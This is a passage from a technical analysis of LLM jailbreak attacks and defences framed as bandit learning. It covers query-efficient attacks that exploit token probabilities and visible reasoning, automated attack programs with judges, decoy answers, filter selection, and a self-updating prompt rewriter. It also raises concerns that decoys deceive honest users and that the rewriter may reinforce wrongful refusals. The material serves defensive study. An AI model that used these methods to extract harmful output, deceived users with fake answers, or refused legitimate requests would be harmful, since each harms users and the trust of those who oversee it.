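Many services return more than an answer. Some show the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and some give developers token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text. An attacker can use both to judge how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how much it helps attackers to see a model's token probabilities or reasoning as well as its answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, with attacks that aimed to get harmful answers, extract a developer's hidden instructions or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Token probabilities cut this to about 100, and visible reasoning to a few dozen. If a company bans accounts after 20 forbidden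 requests, an attacker needs 50 accounts with answers alone, five with token probabilities and perhaps two with visible reasoning. In the detailed results, however, token probabilities and visible reasoning together reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, so the largest reductions probably don't hold for every model and task.

Kaneko and Baldwin express what an attacker learns from a reply as mutual information, measured in bits:

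$$I(Z;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Z,T)}{p(Z)\,p(T)}\right].$$

Here Z is everything the attacker sees after one query, and T is what they want to know, such as whether the attempt succeeded. The information is zero if Z reveals nothing about T, and one bit if Z settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries needed was close to inversely proportional to the information per query, so twice the information meant roughly half the queries. On a log-log plot, exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1, and the slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that only reworded the request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, because these attacks made little or no use of the extra information.

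### Correcting the lower bound

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem. To keep the probability of error below ε, they write, any attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose the question is whether a filter blocks a certain phrase, both answers are equally likely, and the reply always shows the truth. The reply then carries one bit. For an error probability of 0.1%, the formula requires ten queries, but the attacker knows the answer for certain after one.

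The proof misapplies Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error to missing information. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the inequality implies that N queries must supply at least $1 - h(\varepsilon)$ bits in total, where h(ε) is the uncertainty that remains when the attacker is wrong with probability ε. This is never more than one bit, however small ε is. The proof instead uses $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which doesn't follow. The formula can still hold when the attacker has to recover a long hidden text, because identifying one text among a huge number of possibilities takes many bits.

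For a yes-or-no question, the right quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier in Lai and Robbins's formula. Let P be the distribution of what the attacker sees if a technique works, and Q the distribution if it is useless. An attacker who wants an error probability of at most ε in both cases must, on average, test a useless technique at least

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

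times before dropping it. If the reply always shows the truth, the divergence is infinite and the formula allows a single query.

In the running example, a good technique succeeds on 10% of attempts and a useless one never does. The divergence is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. For an error of 5%, the formula gives 25 queries, close to the 29 consecutive failures the attacker needed in earlier calculations.

The same formula shows what a company gains by hiding near misses. If the visible reasoning shows signs of hesitation in half of a good technique's failures but in only 10% of a useless technique's, the divergence rises to 0.47 and the minimum falls from 25 queries to about six.

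When a single reply reveals very little information, the divergence is roughly four times the mutual information, measured in the same units. The number of queries needed is then inversely proportional to the mutual information, as Kaneko and Baldwin found, but their formula gives a minimum about four times too high.

The theorem also does not fully match a jailbreak, because it concerns how soon an attacker can find out whether something is true, while a jailbreak requires getting the model to produce a harmful answer. In the running example, random picking still takes 200 queries on average, even though a clear refusal tells the attacker at once that an attempt has failed.

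The measurements do not depend on the proof, and they give a company good reason to withhold token probabilities and raw reasoning, at least for requests its filters flag as suspicious. The exact slopes are less reliable, because Kaneko and Baldwin had to estimate the information with a neural network and stopped every attack at 2,000 queries.

### Delayed replies

Suppose the result of each query arrives only after the attacker has sent d more. An attacker can cope by running d + 1 copies of Exp3 in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it has to choose again. Each copy handles T/(d + 1) queries, and their regret bounds add up to

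$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{2TK\ln K}{d+1}} = \sqrt{2(d+1)TK\ln K}.$$

Better methods share the results among all the choices. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their best worst-case growth rate is $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, compared with $\sqrt{KT}$ without a delay. The delay therefore has little effect until it is about as large as the number of techniques. With 100 techniques, a delay of ten queries raises the rate by 5%, a delay of 100 raises it by 41%, and a delay of 1,000 multiplies it by 3.3.

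Delay reduces the attacker's successes even less when success rates stay constant. In the running example, an attacker whose feedback is delayed by 100 queries keeps testing other techniques for 100 queries after the first success, because they don't yet know about it. They get about ten fewer harmful answers from 10,000 queries than the 980 or so they would get without the delay.

These delays are counted in queries, but a company can only impose them in hours. If it holds every reply for a day, an attacker who sends 191 queries one at a time needs more than six months, while one who sends them all at once waits a day. Sending them together loses the attacker nothing, because until the first success the best plan is a fixed list that doesn't depend on the replies. An attacker who wants many answers can work in a few large batches. As the previous section showed, a group that splits a million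 queries into five batches does only about a quarter worse than one that sees every result immediately. With a one-day delay, the five batches take five days.

Delay slows down a search in which each step builds on the last reply. If such a search takes 1,000 steps, an extra minute per reply adds almost 17 hours. But honest users would have to wait too. If the company delays only suspicious requests, the attacker can tell from the delay that a filter has reacted.

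### False results

Several theorems describe how someone can mislead a bandit learner by altering the results it sees. In this work the learner is usually the victim, such as a shop's recommendation system that a dishonest seller wants to manipulate. In jailbreak defence, the attacker is the learner and the defender falsifies the results.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that a manipulator can steer UCB and another standard method with little falsification. The manipulator picks an inferior option and, whenever the learner tries a better one, makes it look worse than the chosen option. The learner soon avoids the better options, so the manipulator rarely has to intervene again, and the total change to the results grows only with the logarithm of T.

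Randomised learners are vulnerable too. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that a manipulator can steer any learner with sublinear regret, including Exp3, towards a target option without knowing which method the learner uses. The manipulator replaces the real results with those of an invented bandit problem in which the target option is best. The learner's regret guarantee then ensures that it uses that option almost all the time. Against Exp3, the total change to the results over $T$ queries is of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 for a million queries, ignoring constants. It falls to order $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000, if the target option always earns at least some fixed minimum.

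A defender can't copy this strategy directly, because making a working technique look like a failure means withholding the harmful answer, which is an ordinary block. The defender can only falsify feedback by making a useless technique look like a success. Jun and colleagues dismiss this approach as inefficient, because the learner keeps using the useless technique and the manipulator has to falsify a result nearly every time. This hardly matters for a company, since it has to send some reply to a blocked request anyway.

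Suppose the company in the running example sends convincing fake answers, or decoys, in response to 20% of attempts that use the 95 useless techniques. Those techniques then appear to work twice as well as the good ones. By Lai and Robbins's formula, a learner that treated every result as genuine would try each good technique only about 380 times in a million queries. It would get about 190 real answers in total, instead of nearly 99,000 without decoys.

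Decoys do an attacker little harm unless there are many of them. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, prove that when nobody can make the best option look worse, the regret of three standard methods, including UCB and Thompson sampling, is at most of the order of the total falsification or of K ln T, whichever is larger.

Learners can also protect themselves against falsified feedback. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that discard an option only when its results are too poor for falsification to explain. If the learner has K options and knows a limit C on the total change to its feedback, the extra regret is of order KC, and no method can do better. If C is unknown, the extra regret of the paper's method is of order KC². With 100 techniques and 100 decoys,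 KC is 10,000 and KC² is a million. These guarantees are useful to an attacker only if decoys are rare, and a company could answer every blocked request with a decoy.

An attacker can detect falsification that starts suddenly. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a test that compares an option's average result at different times and raises an alarm if the averages differ by more than chance would explain. It catches most known manipulations because they push results down partway through. But if a company sends decoys at a constant rate from the first query, the average result stays constant and the test would not raise an alarm.

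The attacker's best protection against falsified feedback is to check it. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that a learner who can look up some of the true results needs only on the order of log T checks to learn as well as it would without interference. With a fixed number of checks v and unlimited falsification, the worst-case regret is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/v}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many checks.

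### A model of decoy answers

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, apply this idea to jailbreaks. Their attacker runs a program that sends many queries and uses a second model, the judge, to pick out the replies that look like successes. A person then checks a few of these by hand. The model has four quantities:

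- $\beta_D$ is the probability that the defence misses a harmful answer and lets it through.
- $\beta_A$ is the probability that the attacker's judge rejects an answer that really is harmful.
- $\gamma_A$ is the probability that the judge accepts a decoy as a success.
- v is the number of accepted answers that the attacker can check by hand.

The calculation assumes the worst case for the defender, in which every query would produce a harmful answer if there were no filter. A query then gives the attacker a real answer that the judge accepts with probability

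$$a = \beta_D(1-\beta_A).$$

If the company refuses plainly, the judge easily recognises the refusals. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $a$, the attacker's chance of at least one success in $n$ queries is $1-(1-a)^n$, which tends to 1 as $n$ grows. With $\beta_D = 5\%$ and $\beta_A = 20\%$, $a$ is 4% and the chance reaches 98% after 100 queries. Soosahabi and Namsani attribute this partly to what the attacker learns from refusals, but the formula holds even if the attacker learns nothing.

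Now suppose the company sends a decoy whenever it catches a harmful answer. The judge accepts a decoy on a share

$$b = \gamma_A(1-\beta_D)$$

of all queries. Only a share a/(a + b) of the accepted answers is real. The chance that at least one of v checked answers is real is therefore at most

$$1-\left(\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^{v},$$

however many queries the attacker sends. If the judge accepts half the decoys, b is 47.5%, and about one accepted answer in 13 is real.

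| Answers checked by hand | Highest chance of finding a real one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

The limit applies to one round of an attack. An attacker who runs ten rounds and checks one answer in each has the same 55% chance as one who checks ten answers in a single round, so the chance of success still tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows.

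With either decoys or plain refusals, the attacker in this example needs 25 queries on average to get the first real answer that the judge accepts. But decoys increase the number of answers the attacker has to read from one to about 13. If a person needs an hour to check each one, that adds about 12 hours of skilled work.

Decoys add more protection when the other safeguards are stronger. In the running example, an attacker who picks techniques at random gets a real answer from 0.5% of queries. If every other query returned a decoy and the judge accepted half of them, the attacker would have to read about 100 accepted answers to find a real one. Even with a technique that works 10% of the time, they would have to read more than five for each real answer. Decoys therefore keep adding work for an attacker who wants many answers, while most other defences lose their effect once the attacker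 knows a good technique.

### Tests of decoys

Soosahabi and Namsani first tested how often decoys fool automated judges. They wrote a decoy for each of 500 harmful requests and gave the decoys to six judges, which accepted between 43% and 98% of them on average.

They then ran three published attack programs on 50 harmful goals, against two models behind the same filter. The models were Vicuna 13B, an older open-weight model, and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses requests. The table shows the number of goals for which each attack obtained a harmful answer.

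| Attack program | Model attacked | With plain refusals | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Vicuna 13B | 10 | 0 |
| First | Llama 3 8B | 10 | 1 |
| Second | Vicuna 13B | 5 | 0 |
| Second | Llama 3 8B | 5 | 0 |
| Third | Vicuna 13B | 3 | 0 |
| Third | Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0 |

Altogether, 41 of 300 runs succeeded against plain refusals and one of 300 against decoys. Much of the difference arose because the programs stop at the first apparent success. The first program stopped after about seven attempts on average against decoys, compared with 34 to 38 against refusals. A person who noticed that the answer was worthless could have restarted the program.

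The attacks also came from models that are weak by the standards of 2026: GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first version of Gemma 7B and the same altered Llama 3 8B. Both researchers work for Keysight Technologies, which sells test equipment and security testing tools, so an independent test with stronger attackers would be valuable.

Soosahabi and Namsani also tested an attacker who expects decoys. They told the second program's judge to give low scores to answers that seem cooperative but contain nothing usable, and had the program repeat any apparently successful query three times. Against Vicuna with decoys, the modified program succeeded on two of the 50 goals instead of none, but it still accepted a decoy as its final result on 35.

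Combining several judges helps the attacker more. Under the most lenient rule Soosahabi and Namsani tried, a panel of six judges accepted 71% of decoys and rejected 3% of harmful answers. Under the strictest rule, it accepted 8% of decoys and rejected 18% of harmful answers. If the filter misses 5% of harmful answers, switching from the most lenient rule to the strictest raises the limit from 7% to 35% for one check and from 29% to 88% for five.

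An earlier system, ProAct, gave more mixed results. Whenever the protected model refuses, a second model writes a decoy and a third checks that it looks convincing. Zhao, Peng and colleagues tested ProAct with four attack programs on six models and four sets of harmful requests in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2026, first released in October 2025). In half of the 96 combinations, the attack success rate fell below 5%. But a program that spreads its attack over a whole conversation often succeeded. On one set of requests, its success rate against GPT-5 mini fell from 54% to 29%, and on another, its rate against a small Qwen model fell only from 97% to 78%.

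Here too, decoys worked mainly by making programs stop early. Early stopping accounted for an average of 69% of the successful defences in the set of requests where Zhao and colleagues measured it. As evidence that refusals help attackers improve, they also cite one program whose cumulative success rate against an input filter rose from 12% at the first step to 100% at the fifth. These figures cover only attacks that eventually succeeded, so they had to reach 100% whether or not the program learned from the refusals.

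A stronger judge may not be enough to detect decoys. Zhao and colleagues had two models rate 100 of ProAct's decoys on a scale from 1 to 5 for how fully they complied with the harmful request. The average rating was 4.80 from GPT-4.1 mini and 4.52 from the more capable GPT-5.

### When the attacker can test the answer

Decoys protect little when an attacker can check answers easily. Someone who asks for a program that breaks into a computer can test it on their own machine. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their model. In the example above, this attacker wouldn't need a judge and would have a working answer after 20 queries on average instead of 25.

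An attacker can tell at a glance whether a scam message is usable, but instructions for a biological weapon are much harder to check. A decoy might mislead the attacker for weeks, and testing it could take a laboratory and skills that they lack. A single real answer can also do the most harm in this area, so forcing the attacker to check answers helps the defender more here than it does against scams.

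A decoy for such a request has to look right to the attacker without containing anything useful. Soosahabi and Namsani first asked a model with its refusals removed to write harmless decoys, and found that some of the most convincing ones contained real harmful content. Their final method shuffles the words of the request before a model expands them into text, which makes a usable answer much less likely.

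### Honest users and honest providers

A filter that sends decoys will also send them to honest users it flags by mistake. Someone who gets a refusal knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose may act on a plausible, meaningless answer. When misuse is rare, most flags are false, so most decoys would go to honest users.

Neither study measured this harm. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct did not change scores on an instruction-following test, but ProAct sends decoys only after a refusal, and models seldom refuse the harmless tasks in that test. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they did not study the effect on ordinary users and say that a clear refusal may sometimes be necessary. They consider decoys better suited to systems where software agents interact with each other and there is no person to confuse.

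A company could reserve decoys for accounts with several serious flags and keep plain refusals for everyone else. An attacker would then get accurate feedback until their account reached the threshold, and could get it again by opening a new account. Linking accounts would make the threshold harder to evade, but any honest user who crossed it would receive fake answers without knowing they had reason to appeal.

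Deliberate deception also puts a provider's reputation at risk. Complaints led Anthropic to promise to make a hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 visible. A provider can't make decoys visible in the same way, because a labelled decoy is just a refusal. Soosahabi and Namsani warn that training a model to mislead some users might also make it less truthful with others, and suggest having a separate small model generate the decoys.

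A company could instead announce that it sometimes uses decoys, without saying when. Soosahabi and Namsani point to earlier research in which believing that a system might be deceptive was enough to deter attackers. The announcement would give every attacker a reason to doubt real harmful answers, but it would also make correct answers harder to trust for legitimate users such as toxicologists.

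## Defenders that learn which safeguard to use

A company may not know which of its safeguards works best against the attacks it will face. It can find out by acting as the learner itself and treating safeguard settings, such as different filters or levels of strictness, as the arms.

### What Exp3 guarantees a defender

Take the game with two filters, each of which lets one technique through 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Suppose the company runs Exp3 over 10,000 attacks and finds out after each one whether it succeeded. The bound on its regret is

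$$\sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 \times \ln 2} \approx 167,$$

so attackers can expect at most about 167 more harmful answers than the better filter would have allowed on its own.

| What the attackers do | Better filter alone | Fair coin | Exp3, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use technique 1 | 200 | 1,100 | 367 |
| Use each technique half the time | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,267 |

Attackers can't push the limit above 1,267. Each technique's success rates against the two filters add up to 22%, so the better filter never lets through more than 11% of attacks on average. The coin has a lower worst case, but a company has to know the success rates to be sure that 50/50 is the right mix. A company can use Exp3 without knowing them, and Exp3 does much better than the coin against attackers who keep using one technique.

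Researchers also call a method with sublinear regret "no-regret", but a no-regret defender can still let through 1,100 harmful answers if every available setting is that weak.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out a single catastrophic answer. Suppose one filter stops everything and the other lets 20% of attacks through. Exp3 starts by choosing each with equal probability, so the first attack has a 10% chance of success, and the proof of the bound allows up to 92 harmful answers in total. That much harm may be acceptable while a defender learns to stop scams. For biological weapons, a company would do better to compare filters by red-teaming, where a failure does no harm.

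### Successes that the company never sees

A company sees the attempts its filters block, but a harmful answer that gets through looks like ordinary traffic until someone finds it. If blocked attempts fall from 98 to 80 a day after a change of filter, the company can't tell from that count whether there are fewer attacks or the new filter misses 18 more a day.

Bandit theorists call this partial monitoring, because what the learner observes differs from its reward. The learner can succeed only if it can eventually tell from its observations which option is better.

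Choosing the filter at random for each message solves part of the problem, because both filters then face the same mix of attacks. A filter either blocks an attack or misses it, so the one that blocks more also misses fewer. The company can therefore run Exp3 with confirmed blocks as rewards, without observing any misses. Harmless messages produce no reward under either filter, so they do not affect the bound by Auer and colleagues that depends on the best option's total reward. With 10,000 attacks, this bound allows about 310 more harmful answers than the better filter alone would.

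Staff still have to check the blocked messages, because otherwise a filter that blocked every message would win the comparison. Even then, the comparison shows only which filter is better. The company can't tell whether either is good enough, because an attack that gets past both never appears in the data.

A filter that learns message by message has a similar problem, called apple tasting because you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies a learner that labels each item 0 or 1 and sees the correct label only after answering 1. For a filter, 1 would mean "harmful", so the filter would block the message and someone would check it. If the filter labels a message that uses a new jailbreak technique 0, the message goes through and nobody corrects the mistake. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose which item to label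 next, much as a reviewer chooses which conversation to open.

The company could block some messages that look harmless and check those too, but most of them would come from honest users. It could also send the answers and audit a sample afterwards. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a closely related problem in which one option, the "revealing action", gives the learner full feedback whenever the learner chooses it. An audit also gives full feedback if the company works out what every setting would have done with the message.

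The cost of auditing follows from the argument behind Exp3. If the company audits n of T attacks at random and scales up the results to represent the rest, its regret is at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n}}.$$

| Attacks audited, out of 10,000 | Largest number of extra harmful answers with two filters |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 372 |
| 100 | 1,177 |

Audits also cost money and staff time. If one audit costs as much as c harmful answers, the best choice of n makes the combined cost at most

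$$3\left(\frac{c\,T^2\ln K}{2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This comes to about 211 with some 7,000 audits when c is 0.01, and about 980 with 326 audits when c is 1. It grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for an attacker who is penalized for switching techniques.

These figures count audited attacks, which are hard to find. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample has to cover 100 million conversations to include 1,000 attacks. If auditors read only flagged conversations, they would need 1.3 million at the rates used earlier for Anthropic's self-assessment, where about one flag in 1,300 is correct. But they would never see a technique that fools both the filter and the flagging system, so the company also has to sample some unflagged traffic. If it reads one unflagged conversation in 10,000, each attack it finds there has to count as 10,000.

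### Committing to a mix of safeguards

Attackers often study a defence before they act. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and picks the best response. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender who can't protect every target at once. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used algorithms for these games to randomise their patrols.

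Suppose a company has a thorough checker that it can run on either biology requests or scam requests, but not both. The company checks biology with probability p and scams with probability 1 − p, and only unchecked requests succeed. If a biology answer is worth 3 to the attacker and a scam message is worth 2, the attacker expects 3(1 − p) from biology and 2p from scams. These are equal at p = 60%.

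With p at 61%, the attacker chooses scams and succeeds 61% of the time. With p at 59%, the attacker chooses biology and succeeds 41% of the time. If a biology answer does ten times as much harm as a scam message, lowering p from 61% to 59% raises the expected harm per attempt from 0.61 to 4.1. The best mix is very close to a much worse one, and the company has to find it without knowing what the attacker wants.

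In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) solve this problem for a sequence of different attackers. They assume that each attacker belongs to one of k known types, sees the defender's mix exactly and responds perfectly. They divide all possible mixes into regions within which each type's choice of target stays the same. Inside a region, the defender's payoff changes linearly, so a best mix lies at or very near a corner. The defender needs to learn only which of finitely many corners is best.

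With $n$ targets, $k$ attacker types and $T$ attacks, regret is of order $\sqrt{Tn^2k\log(nk)}$ if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, and of order $T^{2/3}nk\log^{1/3}(nk)$ if the defender sees only which target was attacked. For ten targets, five types and a million attacks, these formulas give about 44,000 and 790,000, ignoring constants. Knowing the attacker's type therefore makes a large difference to regret, which is one reason to link accounts and investigate incidents.

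*Learning in Auctions* (2015) notes that the method must track exponentially many mixes, and gives another method with a total regret of $2\sqrt{kT}$, about 4,500 in this example.

These guarantees require the defender to know the possible attacker types in advance, so a company can't rely on them if it has never seen a certain kind of attacker. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, some sequence of attackers forces a regret of at least T/2, even when the defender learns each type afterwards. In their proof, each new attacker halves the range of mixes that work, and the defender has to guess which half remains, even though one mix would have worked against all the attackers in hindsight.

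Their bound for a defender who sees only the targets also requires the sequence of attackers to be fixed in advance. The bound for known types holds even if each attacker's type depends on what the defender did before. One method that achieves this bound keeps the same mix for about √T rounds at a time, or 1,000 rounds when T is a million, which gives attackers time to work out the mix and respond to it.

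### Learning with no prior knowledge

*Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) drops the assumption that the defender knows the possible attackers. The defender knows neither the payoffs nor how attackers behave, and sees results only at the targets it protected. The paper does assume that attackers can't see the defender's current choice, although they may react to anything that happened in earlier rounds.

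The method keeps a running estimate of how much protecting each target would have gained. In most rounds, it adds random noise to these estimates and protects the targets with the highest totals. In the remaining rounds, it chooses targets at random so that it never permanently stops protecting any of them.

Suppose a company can screen each message for only ten of 100 known techniques. Over 10,000 attacks, the theorem guarantees that it catches at most about 1,800 fewer than the best fixed set of ten would have. If attackers use only five techniques, the best set catches every attack, so the company catches at least about 8,200. But if the attacks are spread evenly over all 100 techniques, the best set catches only 1,000, and the guarantee allows the company to catch none.

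Xu and colleagues simulated five types of attacker, with the same numbers of targets and defences. Their method's average regret fell against all five within 1,000 rounds. A similar method without the extra random choices failed against two types, one that always attacked the same targets and one that responded to the defender's past behaviour. A method that modelled human attackers did not do clearly better than theirs, though it used far more information.

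### Attackers who mislead the defender

A patient attacker may use a worse attack at first so that the defender learns to guard against the wrong attacks. In the example with two subjects, the attacker could send scam requests for a month so that the company moves its checker to scams, then switch to biology requests.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show that a defender can remove most of this incentive by reacting slowly. Their attacker values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of its present value. If the defender waits D rounds before acting on what it sees, a misleading attack can gain the attacker at most

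$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ at 0.99, the attacker cares mainly about the next 100 rounds, and a delay of about 920 rounds reduces the possible gain to 1% of the largest possible payoff from a single round. With γ at 0.999, the same reduction requires a delay of about 11,500 rounds. A state-backed group that plans years ahead would therefore be very hard to discourage this way.

They give a method for security games with n targets that has regret of order $n(\log T + \frac{1}{1-\gamma})$, apart from logarithmic factors. It assumes a single long-lived attacker who sees the mix, and payoffs that change neither too slowly nor too abruptly as protection increases. Each target the attacker might choose must be the best choice over a reasonably wide range of mixes. The simplest version requires γ as an input, and another works without it but has somewhat higher regret.

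Reacting slowly conflicts with rapid patching, which works best when a company fixes a weakness within hours. The company could patch confirmed jailbreaks immediately and wait longer before moving its checkers from one subject to another, but the theorem would no longer cover everything the company does.

### Exploiting a predictable learner

Attackers can exploit a defender who never randomises (see the first section). *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example in which a defender who always uses the strategy with the best record so far loses at least 7/12 of a point every six rounds, or about 970 points over 10,000 rounds.

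Exp3 chooses at random, but a patient opponent can still predict which options it will favour. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call a method mean-based if it rarely uses an option whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. Common versions of Exp3 are mean-based. The table adapts their example to a defender with three settings and an attacker who changes tactics halfway through. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

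| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | just above 0, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Second half | −1, 0 | +1, −2 | 0, +2 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the defender first settles on setting A. When the attacker changes tactics halfway through, A soon falls behind. Setting B would now be best, but it has already lost 5,000 points, and making them up would take the whole second half. The defender therefore uses C, and the attacker gains 2 points a round, or almost 10,000 in total. An attacker who had to commit to a single mix of tactics could not have gained anything on average.

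The defender's regret is close to zero because no single setting would have earned more than about zero over both halves. Swap regret captures the mistake by comparing each setting with the alternatives on only the rounds when the defender used it. Replacing C with B in the second half would have gained about 5,000 points.

Deng and colleagues prove that the attacker can't gain more this way, apart from terms that become negligible over many rounds, if any one of three conditions holds:

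- the defender has only two settings;
- whatever one side gains, the other loses;
- the defender's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The two-filter game meets the first two conditions if the company cares only about harmful answers. A real company has more settings and also wants to avoid refusing honest users, so it should use a method with low swap regret. A known conversion turns ordinary no-regret methods into ones with low swap regret.

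An attacker who runs Exp3 has the same weakness. Suppose a company can block only one of two techniques at a time, and each works on 10% of attempts when open. The company leaves technique 1 open for 5,000 queries, then blocks it and opens technique 2. Technique 2 needs another 5,000 queries to match technique 1's record, so the attacker keeps trying technique 1 and gets about 500 harmful answers instead of 1,000. But the company could also have limited the attacker to about 500 by tossing a coin before each query to decide which technique to block. When both sides count the same harmful answers, as here, a planned switch can't do much better than the best random mix.

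Traps can help a defender when the two sides value outcomes differently, for example when the attacker values the bait but it does little harm. Committing to the best mix is guaranteed to work against a no-regret learner only when there is a single opponent. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a player facing two such learners does worse than that mix should ensure.

### When low regret means poor results

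Attackers who react to a change of safeguard can also force a defender to choose between low ordinary regret and low policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves the conflict mentioned earlier with an opponent that remembers the learner's last two choices. Applied to a company's filters, the rules would be:

- If the company used the same filter in the last two rounds and keeps it, it earns half a point.
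- If it used the same filter in the last two rounds and now changes, it earns one point.
- If its last two filters differed, it earns nothing, whatever it does now.

A company that never changes its filter earns 5,000 points in 10,000 rounds, and no other plan does noticeably better. Yet its ordinary regret is about 5,000, because in every round another filter would have earned a full point. The company can keep ordinary regret low only by changing filters so often that it earns nothing in almost every round.

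This conflict largely disappears if both sides run stable methods such as Exp3, whose choices shift only slightly when the opponent's last few moves change. If the last $m$ moves matter, policy regret over $T$ rounds exceeds ordinary regret by at most the order of $m\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 when $m$ is 10 and $T$ is 10,000. A human attacker may react far more abruptly than Exp3, in which case the company can't rely on this bound.

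### A defence that updates itself during an attack

In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) built a defence that learns while attackers refine their attempts. A small language model rewrites every message before the protected model sees it. Kaneko and colleagues first trained the rewriter to recover the plain request behind a jailbreak attempt, then rewarded it when the protected model refused harmful requests and gave good answers to harmless ones.

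The rewriter keeps learning in use, with an update after every five messages. When the protected model refuses a message, the system treats the message as harmful and trains the rewriter to make that refusal more likely. Since an attacker tends to send many similar messages, the system shrinks any part of an update that repeats the direction of earlier updates. It also retrains the rewriter on old examples so that it doesn't lose what it learned from them.

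They tested it with automated attacks that adjust to the model's replies, using four on GPT-4o mini and five on each of the other two models. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text. Prompt restoration had the lowest average of the five earlier rewriting defences they compared on all three models.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 13B | Llama 3 70B |
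|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| Prompt restoration | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| New rewriter, no updates in use | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| New rewriter, with updates | 28% | 35% | 32% |

Learning during the attack therefore lowered the success rate by 15 to 23 percentage points. The attacks still succeeded on roughly three requests in ten, so an attacker with several requests would probably get an answer to at least one.

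Answers to harmless requests did not get worse. Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. It fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini and from 7.4 to 7.0 on Llama 3, while prompt restoration raised it to 9.5 and 10.5. However, perplexity does not measure how many harmless requests the system refused.

The system has the apple-tasting problem, since it updates only after a refusal and learns nothing from attacks that succeed. It detects refusals by matching set phrases and treats every refused message as harmful, so when the model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the update makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. About a third of the test messages were harmful, but attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, where false refusals could make up a much larger share of what the system learns from. An attacker might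 also provoke refusals to steer the updates.

Kaneko and colleagues give no regret bound, so the evidence for their method comes from these tests. Developers can also train an attacking model and a defending model against each other before release, as in the safety-training game that Liu and colleagues analysed. Liu and colleagues' guarantee, like a regret bound, still allows occasional harmful answers.
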